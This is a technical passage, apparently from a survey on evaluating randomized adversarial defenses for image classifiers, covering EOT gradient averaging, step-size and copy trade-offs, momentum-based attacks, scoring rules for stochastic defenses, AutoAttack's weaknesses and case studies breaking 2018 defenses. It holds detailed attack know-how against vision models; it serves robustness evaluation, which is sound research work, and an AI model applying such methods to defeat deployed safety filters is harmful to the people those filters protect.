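If the average gradient stays constant, the long-run behavior is easy to calculate:

| Copies | Step size | Time spent on the right side | Gradients needed to drift to the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/255 | 62% | 50 |
| 1 | 0.5/255 | 93% | 200 |
| 10 | 2/255 | 88% | 160 |

Cutting the step size to a quarter helps about as much as averaging ten copies, for a similar number of gradients. Gao and colleagues likewise found in practice that single-copy attacks did best with small steps, while averaged attacks did better with larger ones. Against k-winners-take-all, a single-copy attack with small steps and an averaged attack with large steps made almost the same progress for the same total number of gradients.

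Small steps can't fully replace averaging over copies, because PGD adds up signs rather than gradients. In the earlier example of a gradient that is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, single-copy steps move the pixel the wrong way 75% of the time, however small they are. Averaging the gradient over 100 copies before taking the sign gives the right direction about 85% of the time. A single-copy attack also can't use a loss based on average probabilities or average logits, since these need several copies at once.

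### What the convergence bound says about steps and copies

The theory of stochastic gradient descent, which follows noisy gradients to the minimum of a function, gives a more general account of the trade. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, prove a bound on how close such a method comes to a point where the true gradient is zero. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single-copy gradient over all pixels together, $C$ the fastest rate at which the true gradient can change, and $D$ a measure of how far the starting loss is from the best possible one. For a constant step size $\alpha$ of at most $1/C$, and with $m$ copies per step, their result implies

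$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J\|^2\ \le\ \frac{D^2}{k\alpha}+\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{m},$$

where the average on the left includes a random choice among the $k$ steps. Larger steps cover the distance faster but let in more noise. The best compromise is $\alpha = D\sqrt{m}/(\sigma\sqrt{k})$, or $1/C$ if that is smaller, and it makes the right side at most

$$\frac{C D^2}{k}+\frac{2D\sigma}{\sqrt{km}}.$$

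The noise term depends only on the product $km$, so 1,000 steps with one copy reduce it as much as 100 steps with ten copies. The other term depends only on the number of steps, so adding copies cannot make up for too few steps. The best step size grows with the square root of $m$, in line with what Gao and colleagues observed.

For a fixed number of gradients, using more than one copy never improves this bound. But the bound applies to plain, unconstrained gradient steps, whereas PGD takes the sign of the gradient and clips the result. Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang (2013), in *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization*, deal with constrained problems. Their method averages a batch of samples at each step and sets the batch size from the total number of samples the user can draw.

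### Defenses with more randomness

Gao and colleagues found a case where averaging helped at equal compute. They attacked smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, trying to make them predict a chosen wrong class. When the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, single-copy PGD did well if it ran for more steps. At a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 steps with 10 copies succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one copy. They conclude that averaging is worthwhile only if the defense is random enough, and that most published defenses were not. They add that their results don't invalidate averaging for stronger evaluations.

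Adv-BNN draws a network's weights from learned Gaussian distributions on every run and averages the outputs of several runs. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, attacked it on the STL-10 image set for 150 steps, after which more steps brought no improvement. Averaging the gradient over several draws of the weights strengthened the attack, lowering accuracy from 37.6% to 30.3% at a perturbation budget of 0.035 and from 21.1% to 8.6% at 0.07. An adversarially trained network with fixed weights kept 30.6% and 10.8%, so the apparent benefit of random weights disappeared. However, Zimmermann doesn't report trying smaller steps, which often made the single-copy attacks of Gao and colleagues work.

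The effect is larger in *DRIFT*, whose defense passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random. The defenders trained the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, which is meant to leave an attacker who averages them with little to follow. PGD on an ImageNet classifier gave these robust accuracies:

| Budget | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
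| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by about 6 points at the smallest budget and 19 at each of the two largest, where accuracy was still falling. However, the paper's main results used only five copies. In those results, this classifier's accuracy at 4/255 was 56.74% with exact gradients and 64.17% with the identity as a surrogate. The surrogate was unnecessary because the filters are differentiable.

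Sampling was also unnecessary. The defense has only four filters, so there are four gradients to average at each step. If the defense picks the filters with equal probability, running each one once gives the exact average. Five random draws take more computation and include all four filters only 23% of the time.

### A stronger attack on random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues did the most to improve the attack. Besides showing that BaRT's trained surrogates were poor, they built the strongest defense of this type that they could, so that careless settings would not explain any weakness they found. They took 33 image transforms, replaced the non-differentiable parts with smooth versions, and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly the defense applied each transform. The defense averaged its output probabilities over 20 runs, and the attacks used 10 copies per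 step by default. The attack budgets were 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy (%) | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.04 | 81.12 |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 85.46 | 61.13 |
| Standard averaged attack | 70.79 | 33.83 |
| New attack | 6.34 | 29.91 |

On Imagenette, the standard attack made the defense look twice as robust as an adversarially trained network without randomness, which kept 37.10%. The new attack showed that the defense was far weaker.

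The new attack computes the sign of a gradient at each step and feeds it into several running totals, called velocities:

$$\hat s=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x\left[\max_{j\neq y}\bar F_j-\bar F_y\right]\right),\qquad v_b\leftarrow \mu_b v_b+\hat s,\qquad x\leftarrow\Pi\left(x+\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}v_b\right).$$

Here $\bar F$ is the average of the logits over the copies, and each of the $B$ velocities $v_b$ has its own constant $\mu_b$ between 0 and 1.

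#### The loss and the skip connections

The expression in square brackets, called the linear loss, is the difference of average scores described earlier as an alternative to cross-entropy.

Sitawarin and colleagues also changed the backward pass. They treated the random defense as a huge collection of networks, one for each possible draw. The attacker sees a few of them at each step and needs an image that also fools the rest, as in a transfer attack. They therefore tried four transfer-attack techniques, and only one helped at every setting. It applies to residual networks, where each block uses a skip connection to add its input $z$ to the output $R(z)$ of its layers. The derivative of a block is $I+J_R$, where $I$ is the identity and $J_R$ is the derivative of $R$. The attack replaces it with $I+0.5J_R$. A gradient path through the layers of ten blocks then counts about a thousandth as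 much as before, while the path along the skip connections keeps its full weight. The reasoning is that skip connections preserve simple image features, which networks tend to share.

The results below compare these changes on Imagenette before the change of optimizer. The first three columns use 10 copies, and the last three use 200 steps.

| Accuracy (%) | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
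|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: average loss | 82.34 | 73.36 | 71.70 | 74.81 | 74.46 | 76.06 |
| Average probabilities | 82.37 | 71.05 | 65.06 | 73.82 | 70.71 | 68.51 |
| Linear loss | 80.67 | 66.11 | 58.26 | 70.67 | 66.59 | 62.48 |
| Linear loss, skip weighting | 80.10 | 63.75 | 51.68 | 66.93 | 62.57 | 59.61 |

Using more copies did not improve the standard attack. For the attack in the last row, quadrupling the steps from 50 to 200 lowered accuracy by 16 points, while quadrupling the copies from 5 to 20 lowered it by 7. More steps were therefore a better use of compute at this stage, which is consistent with the bound for an attack that hasn't yet run for long enough.

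#### Aggregated momentum

Momentum adds each new gradient to a fraction $\mu$ of the previous velocity and moves the image along the total, which becomes the new velocity. If the gradient stays the same, the velocity builds up to $1/(1-\mu)$ times the gradient. If the noise is independent from step to step, it mostly cancels, and the velocity has the same relative noise as an average over $(1+\mu)/(1-\mu)$ gradients. That is 19 gradients for $\mu = 0.9$ and 199 for $\mu = 0.99$, all of which the attacker has already computed. But the old gradients were computed on earlier versions of the image, so a high $\mu$ can make the search overshoot and oscillate.

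*Aggregated Momentum* (Lucas, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduces an optimizer for training networks that avoids having to choose a single momentum constant. It keeps several velocities, each with its own constant, and moves along their average. The default constants are 0, 0.9 and 0.99. The highest builds up speed in directions where the gradient is small but steady, and the lower ones react quickly enough to damp oscillations. Sitawarin and colleagues had found that a single constant worked well only if they retuned it for each dataset and set of transforms. With aggregated momentum, they used six velocities, and any number from four upward gave about the same result.

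The optimizer made the largest difference of the components tested. Aggregated momentum without the new loss reduced accuracy to 23%, while the linear loss and skip weighting without momentum reduced it to 51%. Using all the components together reduced it to 6.34%.

Every attack except the standard one also applied the transforms in the same order to all the copies in a step, and drew a new order for the next step. Making only this change to the standard attack took it from 70.79% to 51.44%, so the drop from 70.79% to 51% without momentum can't be credited to the loss and skip weighting alone.

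#### Gradient variance

Sitawarin and colleagues explain their attack's success by the variance $\sigma^2$ in the convergence bound, because the attack converges faster when the gradients vary less between draws. They measured the variance of the gradients' signs and found that stronger attacks had lower values. Each sign is +1 or −1, so a variance of 1 means that the draws are split evenly between the two. Fixing the order of the transforms lowered the variance from 0.97 to 0.94. For a typical pixel, this means that about 62% of draws agree on the sign instead of 59%. This small increase in agreement makes the average progress per step about 40% larger.

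This explanation fits the fixed order less well than it fits the loss. Copies that share an order vary less, but their gradients are correlated, so averaging them removes less of the error. Perhaps the attack gains because each step follows a clear direction for one order, and the steps together average over the orders.

The component results are for Imagenette and don't explain why the new attack gained only four points on CIFAR-10.

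#### AutoAttack on the same defense

Even with 10-copy averaging, AutoAttack did worse than the standard averaged attack on both datasets. One reason is that its attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried counting an image as broken if the defense misclassified it even once during the attack. Accuracy on Imagenette was then 77.34%, still higher than under the standard attack with the stricter count.

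AutoAttack's mode for random defenses averages over 20 copies. It left 88.62% accuracy, compared with 89.04% under no attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* uses the same mode for its headline figure of 76.63%. A simple transfer attack from another network left that defense with 70.59%, so its true robust accuracy must be lower than 76.63%.

### Increasing both until accuracy stops falling

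The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that PGD typically fools an undefended ImageNet classifier in three steps, while the attack of Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand before accuracy leveled off. The number of copies needed also varies. For the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defense, results leveled off only at about 100 copies.

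Library defaults can't suit all these cases. The averaged PGD attack in torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, takes 10 steps of 2/255 and averages 2 copies by default, which makes 20 gradients per image. Averaging two copies raises the example pixel's chance of moving the right way from 54% to 56%. On the tuned transforms, accuracy stayed above 80% with every loss in the comparison, even with 500 gradients per image.

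The evaluator therefore has to find the settings for each defense:

1. Choose a few hundred test images and use the same ones throughout. Test every finished adversarial image on new random draws.
2. Start with about ten copies and double the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling. Try several step sizes each time, including very small ones.
3. Keep that number of steps and double the number of copies, starting from one. Try larger step sizes as the number grows. If the defense has only a few possible draws, run them all instead.
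4. Double both at once. If accuracy falls again, return to step 2.
5. Repeat the search with a different loss and with momentum.
6. Plot accuracy against steps and against copies, and publish both curves.

The evaluator should plot accuracy against both the number of steps and the number of copies, because either curve alone can hide a weak setting of the other number. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that accuracy falls from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100, always with 5 copies, but gives no curve for copies. The evaluator should also ignore tiny changes in small samples, because one percentage point on 200 images is two images.

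*MemLoss* (2025) reports a flat curve for a defense without randomness. Accuracy under PGD was 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after 500. *MemLoss* presents this as a sign that the gradients are not obfuscated, but an attack whose gradient is zero would produce an even flatter curve.

When the attack's results plateau as copies are added, the estimate has come close to the average gradient, which may not be the best direction for each test run. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared averaged gradients with the gradient for the particular draw that a purification defense used at test time, and found a mean correlation of only 0.17. Adding copies can't close this gap because, under the threat model, the attacker doesn't know the test-time draw.

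Changing the loss and the optimizer, as in step 5, can matter more than repeatedly doubling the number of steps or copies. On Imagenette, increasing the standard attack from 200 to 800 steps lowered the defense's accuracy by less than two points, and increasing it from 5 to 20 copies didn't lower it at all. Both curves seemed to have leveled off at just over 70%, but the new attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 6%.

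## Scoring an attack on a randomized defense

A randomized defense can label an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so before computing robust accuracy, the evaluator has to decide how often the defense must be wrong for the attack to count as a success. Published evaluations use different rules, and the same set of adversarial images can give very different robust accuracy depending on the rule.

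### Five rules for success

Suppose a defense misclassifies an adversarial image with probability $q$ on each independent run. The table gives the chance that the attack succeeds under each rule, for three values of $q$.

| The attack succeeds if the defense is | Formula | $q$ = 20% | $q$ = 60% | $q$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one fresh run | $q$ | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong on average (partial credit) | $q$ | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
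| Wrong on all ten of ten runs | $q^{10}$ | 0.00001% | 0.6% | 60% |
| Wrong by majority vote of 11 runs | $\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}q^k(1-q)^{11-k}$ | 1.2% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| Wrong at least once in ten runs | $1-(1-q)^{10}$ | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Under the averaging rule, an image that fools the defense on 20% of runs counts as a fifth of a success. This gives the same expected accuracy as a single fresh run, but with less noise.

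If every image in a test set fooled the defense on 20% of runs, robust accuracy would be 80% by the first two rules, practically 100% by the ten-of-ten rule, 98.8% by majority vote and 11% by the at-least-once rule. If instead a fifth of the images always fooled it and the rest never did, all five rules would give 80%. Both defenses have the same average accuracy, so it helps to publish each image's error rate as well.

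As the number of votes grows, the defense becomes more consistently right or wrong on each image. For the image with a 20% error rate, the chance of a wrong result from the vote is 10% with three runs, 6% with five, 1.2% with 11 and 0.1% with 21. For the image with a 60% error rate, the chance rises toward 100%, provided the errors all go to the same wrong class. If the errors were spread evenly over six wrong classes, each would get 10% of the votes and the true class 40%, so a defender who picks the most common label would usually be right.

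Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, scored the same attack method under two rules, with ten runs per image. The defense kept 17.19% accuracy when a single misclassification counted as a successful attack, and 39.45% when the majority vote had to be wrong.

Athalye and colleagues used the ten-of-ten rule in 2018 to show that their attacks did not depend on luck. An image with an error rate below 74% would be misclassified ten times out of ten less than 5% of the time. Against random resizing and padding, all their images passed, and each produced the wrong class they had chosen. The rule favors the defense, so it is convincing when an attacker uses it. A defender should not use it, because a defense that got every image wrong on 80% of runs could still score 89% robust accuracy.

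### Matching the rule to the setting

If the attacker has one chance, the right measure is accuracy on a fresh run, which the evaluator can estimate by averaging over many runs. If the defense takes a vote over several runs, the evaluator should use the same number of votes as the deployed system.

Many attackers can try more than once. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can resubmit the same input indefinitely. An image with a 20% error rate then gets through after five tries on average, and has a 95% chance of getting through within 14. Even an image with a 1% error rate has a 95% chance within 299 tries. Any error rate above zero is eventually enough, so the useful measure is the number of tries needed. If a login system locks the account after ten failures, the at-least-once rule with ten tries is the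 appropriate score.

Repetition can also help the defender. Suppose a website rescans every uploaded picture daily and deletes it the first time the filter recognizes it. The attacker needs the filter to be wrong on every scan, so the ten-of-ten rule tests whether the picture would stay up for its first ten days.

The rules can be combined. If the defender takes 11 votes per prediction and the attacker gets ten tries, the image with a 20% error rate succeeds 11% of the time, compared with 89% without voting. Each prediction then takes 11 times as much computation.

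Sitawarin and colleagues treat the at-least-once rule as a different threat model and say that the best attack for it would be very different from EOT. The difference may be smaller than they suggest. For an attacker who resubmits one image, the chance of at least one success always rises with the image's error rate $q$, so the image with the highest $q$ is the best choice whether the attacker has one try or ten. But EOT maximizes the average loss, which can rise on every run without changing any label. An attacker who needs only one mistake would do better with a loss that rewards changed labels.

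If an attack is scored as successful when it fools the defense at least once, only tries on the finished image should count. Kassis and colleagues describe an evaluation that runs the defense ten times at every attack step and declares success if any run gives a wrong answer. Over 100 steps, the attack gets up to 1,000 chances. If the error rate stayed at 0.5% per run, the evaluation would record a success 99.3% of the time, while an attacker who submitted the final image ten times would succeed only 4.9% of the time.

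### Persistent attackers and voting defenders

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defenders should avoid randomness where they can. They call the danger of repeated tries the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a defense labels an image correctly with probability $p$ on each try, it labels the image correctly on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$.

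Their alternative is to fix the random seed, so that the defense always gives the same answer for the same image. Suppose there are 100 images and $p$ is 0.8 for each. Both versions get about 80 images right on the first try. After ten tries, the random version has been right every time on only about 11 images, while the fixed version has been right every time on the same 80 or so.

They measured this on randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies, by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes. The images had no adversarial perturbation, so the simulated attacker only resubmitted them. Accuracy fell below the fixed version's for every number of votes they tried, including the 100 the original defense used.

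This comparison assumes that the attacker submits the same image each time. An attacker who changes a few pixels between tries may get different answers from the fixed version too.

A defender can also remove most of the nag factor without fixing the seed, by taking a majority vote over enough runs. With 101 votes, an image with a 20% error rate fools the majority less than once in ten billion tries. Near ties are still a risk. At an error rate of 45%, the vote is wrong about 16% of the time, so at least one of ten tries succeeds about 82% of the time. Randomized smoothing also needs fresh noise for its proof of robustness, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the seed forfeits that proof.

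They also tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attack by running PGD on random and fixed versions of three defenses. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each prediction used about five noisy copies. A purification defense based on an energy model, which scores how natural an image looks, gave nearly identical results in both versions.

The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noise into images. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. The 21-point gap between fresh and fixed noise may not be real robustness, since random noise also makes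 the attack harder to run, and stronger attacks have since lowered DiffPure's accuracy considerably.

A deterministic version of a defense is much easier to evaluate. Plots of the loss surface and black-box attacks are more informative without randomness, and a brute-force check becomes possible. Lucas and colleagues choose one to six directions around an image, test a grid of points along them, and compare the result with PGD restricted to the same directions. On k-winners-take-all, the grid found 95% of the images that any of their searches could break, while PGD from a single start found 63%. On an ordinary network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The larger gap on the defended network shows that it still had adversarial examples, which were only harder to find by following the gradient.

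They recommend that anyone who publishes a randomized defense also evaluate a deterministic version. This is a sensible extra test, but the randomized version still needs its own score if that is the version people will use.

### Why AutoAttack misjudges random defenses

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses. It runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, the gradient-free Square Attack, and FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

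These attacks usually stop at the first misclassification. That works against a deterministic classifier, which will misclassify the same image every time, but it can overstate success against a randomized one. If a random defense misclassifies an unmodified image on 2% of runs, an attack that left the image unchanged but checked it after each of 100 steps would record a success 87% of the time.

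Stopping early can make the attack look too strong if the evaluator counts the lucky misclassification, or too weak if the evaluator retests the saved image, because the attack stopped before the image fooled the defense reliably. Sitawarin and colleagues saw both effects when they ran AutoAttack's random mode on their tuned defense. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 88.62% when they retested the saved images, but 83.83% when they counted any misclassification during the attack.

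Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) show in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* that adversarial images can be fragile even when the classifier is deterministic. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network, then added random noise of up to 8/255 to the finished images.

| Attack | Accuracy before noise | Accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 0.39% | 56.41% |
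| FAB | 0.04% | 84.37% |

Wu and colleagues explain that Square Attack tends to stop at its first success, while FAB is designed to find images close to the decision boundary. PGD keeps increasing the loss and moves well past the boundary.

Croce and Hein anticipated some of these problems. For random defenses, they dropped FAB and averaged each PGD gradient over 20 runs. They also changed Square Attack to accept a change only if it improved the loss averaged over 20 runs, and cut its iterations from 5,000 to 1,000 because each iteration now took more computation. They scored the finished images over five runs and, for each image, kept the attack that did best on average. The random mode that Sitawarin and colleagues used runs only the two versions of PGD.

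This procedure worked well on the random defenses available in 2020. In all nine cases Croce and Hein tested, it measured lower accuracy than reported, by more than 10 points in seven. The standard deviation over five runs was never above 0.85 points. In six cases, randomness mattered so little that they could attack a model as if it were deterministic and reuse the attacked images on its variants. The tuned transformations of Sitawarin's group were far more random.

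Buntender's *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of AutoAttack, changes how the software selects images. The original stops attacking an image once the defense misclassifies it, even if only once, so it never runs the later, possibly stronger attacks on that image. The modified version tests each candidate several times and keeps the most reliable one. The evaluator still has to find suitable numbers of steps and copies.

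### Scoring the images in a separate script

The safest procedure is to let the attack produce images and leave the scoring to a separate program:

1. Attack every test image, including those the defense misclassified at first, and save the final version of each.
2. Load the saved images in a new script. Check that every pixel is between 0 and 1 and within the budget of its original value.
3. Run the complete defense many times on each clean and adversarial image, using seeds that the attack never used, and store every label.
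4. Calculate accuracy under the rule that fits the setting, and report the number of runs, tries or votes.
5. Repeat the attack with other seeds and report the spread.

Zhang and colleagues attack every image in this way, including those the defense gets wrong before the attack. Skipping those images is harmless for a deterministic classifier, but it can inflate the robust accuracy of a randomized defense. Suppose a randomized defense labels each of 1,000 clean images correctly on 90% of runs. In one clean run, the defense gets about 100 images wrong, and an attack that skips them leaves them unmodified. On the next run, the defense gets about 90 of them right. It would then have about 9% robust accuracy even if the attack made it misclassify the other 900 images every time.

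The budget check is useful even though PGD clips at every step, because a bug in one published attack let its images exceed the budget. Saving an image can also push it over the budget. A budget of 0.031 is 7.9 of the 255 steps between black and white, so storing the image with whole-number color values can round a change up to 8. The script should check the same file that it passes to the defense.

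An evaluator who stores every label can calculate several scores without running the defense again. For example, they can split 110 labels per image into ten separate votes of 11.

#### Which image to save

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, built such a separate validation step for purification defenses. They warn against reporting the first image that fools the defense during the attack. In the example they plot, that image's loss was much lower than the level where the loss stabilized after about 20 steps. They save the last image from ordinary PGD and the highest-loss image from the AutoAttack version, and the two choices gave robust accuracies within one point of each other on three defenses.

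Du and colleagues also applied their validation to DiffAttack, an earlier attack on purification. The DiffAttack paper reported 46.88% robust accuracy for a diffusion defense. On their test images, Du and colleagues measured 55.49% with one purified copy per image and 61.57% with 50 copies. The original figure came from a separate evaluation, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

Validation takes little time compared with the attack. For a defense with 1,500 purification steps, validation took 27 seconds per image, while a full evaluation took 13 minutes.

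#### How many runs

Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images to see how much the result depended on chance. They made 1, 30 or 50 purified copies of each image and averaged the classifier's scores over the copies before choosing a label.

| Purified copies per image | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 5.36 points |
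| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 1.67 points |

Each of the 60 images accounts for 1.67 percentage points, so at 50 copies neighboring trials differed by one image. Three trials are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but the direction matches what theory predicts.

However, averaging the scores also turns a defense that predicts from one run into one that combines 50, which is closer to the voting rule. In a larger test on 510 images, going from one copy to 50 raised clean accuracy from 88.82% to 93.33%. Robust accuracy fell from 43.53% to 41.76% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but rose from 70.00% to 77.65% under a weaker attack that limits the overall size of the change. Averaging made the result for each image more consistent, whether most runs had classified it correctly or incorrectly.

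To measure a defense that really does predict from one run, the evaluator should score each run separately and average the accuracies. If there are $S$ images with error rates $q_i$ and the script runs the defense $R$ times on each, the defense's randomness contributes a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{S}\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{S}q_i(1-q_i)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\sqrt{SR}}.$$

For 60 images this is at most 6.5 points with one run and 0.9 points with 50.

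Purifying each adversarial image once and averaging over a test set gives an unbiased estimate of single-run accuracy. By the formula, the defense's randomness gives this estimate a standard deviation of at most 3.1 points on the 256 images per dataset that Kassis and colleagues use. They make the common criticism that testing with a single purification is statistically invalid, and one run does reveal very little about any particular image. A single run per image is a more serious problem for the other rules, since it can't show how the defense would fare against repeated tries or with a vote.

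For defenses that average over random copies, Du and colleagues suggest comparing the true class's score with the highest wrong score over repeated trials. They found 50 copies sufficient when the two scores were well separated, but near ties need more. For example, if the average gap is a fifth of its standard deviation from copy to copy, and the variation is roughly normal, the prediction differs from the one the average gap implies 42% of the time with one copy, 8% with 50 and 2% with 100.

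More runs can't make up for too few images. At an accuracy of about 57%, the result has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across random samples of 60 images, however many times the script runs the defense on each image. The evaluator should report this uncertainty separately from the spread between runs, which can be very small and make a result from a small test set look far more precise than it is.

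## What the techniques broke in 2018 and 2020, and why

Athalye and colleagues tested their techniques on defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They chose the nine accepted papers that reported white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly.

The budgets below are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, except those marked RMS, which limit the root-mean-square change per pixel.

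| Defense | Test set, budget | Reported accuracy | After attack | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| The same, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, 0.005 RMS | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA, EOT or both |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 77% (at 0.016) | 0%, later corrected to 0.1% | EOT, later BPDA |
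| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 33% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 RMS | 70% to over 95% (no budget) | 55% | BPDA |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Not proposed as a defense | 5% | High-confidence examples |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Claim held | 47% | None needed |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% | None needed |

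### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry $k$ is 1 if the pixel is brighter than $k/10$. The encoding has no useful derivative, so its designers built their own attack, which searched over the encoded values. Accuracy under this attack was 50%, and it rose to 80% when they trained the network on the examples the attack produced.

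For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues used the surrogate

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1),$$

where $l$ is the number of levels. Rounding every entry up gives the real encoding. (The paper says to round down, which would set nearly every entry to 0 and is presumably a slip.) The slope is 1 for entries that are switched on and 0 for the rest.

This surrogate is crude. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, a pixel at 0.69 can cross only the threshold at 0.7, and the entry for that threshold has a slope of zero. The pixel's whole gradient comes from six other entries, which can't change within the budget. The attack still cut accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, probably because neighboring entries carry similar information about brightness, so the network's response to one roughly predicts its response to the next.

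In the original evaluation, adversarial examples computed on a different, adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%, which suggested that the white-box attack was weak. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Training had made the network robust to a weak attack but not to a stronger one.

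### Input transformations

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five ways of altering an image before classification. The three simple ones were cropping and rescaling, reducing each color value to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. The fourth, total variance minimization, drops a random half of the pixels and reconstructs a smooth image from the rest. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs, choosing each patch at random from the ten closest matches in a database of a million.

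Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random. They criticized adversarial training because the resulting network is differentiable and so open to gradient attacks. But in their tests, the attacker had the network's weights and didn't know about the defense, so it never tried to get through the transformations.

One of the comparisons by Guo and colleagues was unfair. Under an iterative attack called DeepFool, a combination of three transformations kept 51.51% accuracy and an adversarially trained network kept 1.84%. However, only the attacker facing the adversarially trained network knew the whole system, an advantage that Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

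An attacker who knows about the transformations can defeat each one with standard techniques. Athalye and colleagues used EOT for cropping, BPDA with the identity function for bit reduction and JPEG, and a combination of the two for total variance minimization and quilting. Even at the smallest perturbation budget in the original paper, about 1% of the image's overall size, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave every image the wrong label the attackers had chosen for it. They acknowledge that quilting may better resist an attacker who lacks full details of the process.

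### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning, or SAP, randomly sets some of a network's activations (the values inside it) to zero. In each layer the defense makes $r$ random draws that favor large activations, and zeroes every activation that it never drew. An activation that makes up a share $p$ of the layer's total survives with probability

$$1-(1-p)^r.$$

The defense then divides each survivor by this probability, which keeps the activation's average value unchanged.

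Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) introduced stochastic activation pruning (SAP) in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. They motivated it with game theory, where the best strategy against an opponent is often a random one. The 2018 case study describes their evaluation as single-step only, but the published paper also contains an iterative attack that averages over ten random copies per step. At a budget of 4/255, that attack took only four steps and left 76.7% accuracy, while adversarial examples from the undefended network left 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues explained the gap by saying that iterative attacks on SAP are noisier and need more computation, which is a reason to distrust the 76.7%.

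Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten copies, but they ran the attack for longer and fixed a numerical fault in which dividing by survival probabilities close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

The original attack on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) targeted a faulty copy of the defense. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the real SAP averages its output over many runs and the copy did not. To reach the same clean accuracy of about 83%, the copy needed twice as many draws per layer. Doubling the draws raises the chance that an activation of average size survives from about 63% to about 86%, so the copy pruned far less.

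On the correct version, with outputs averaged over 100 runs, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong class less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps. Examples transferred from the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the pruning on the forward pass but skipped it on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

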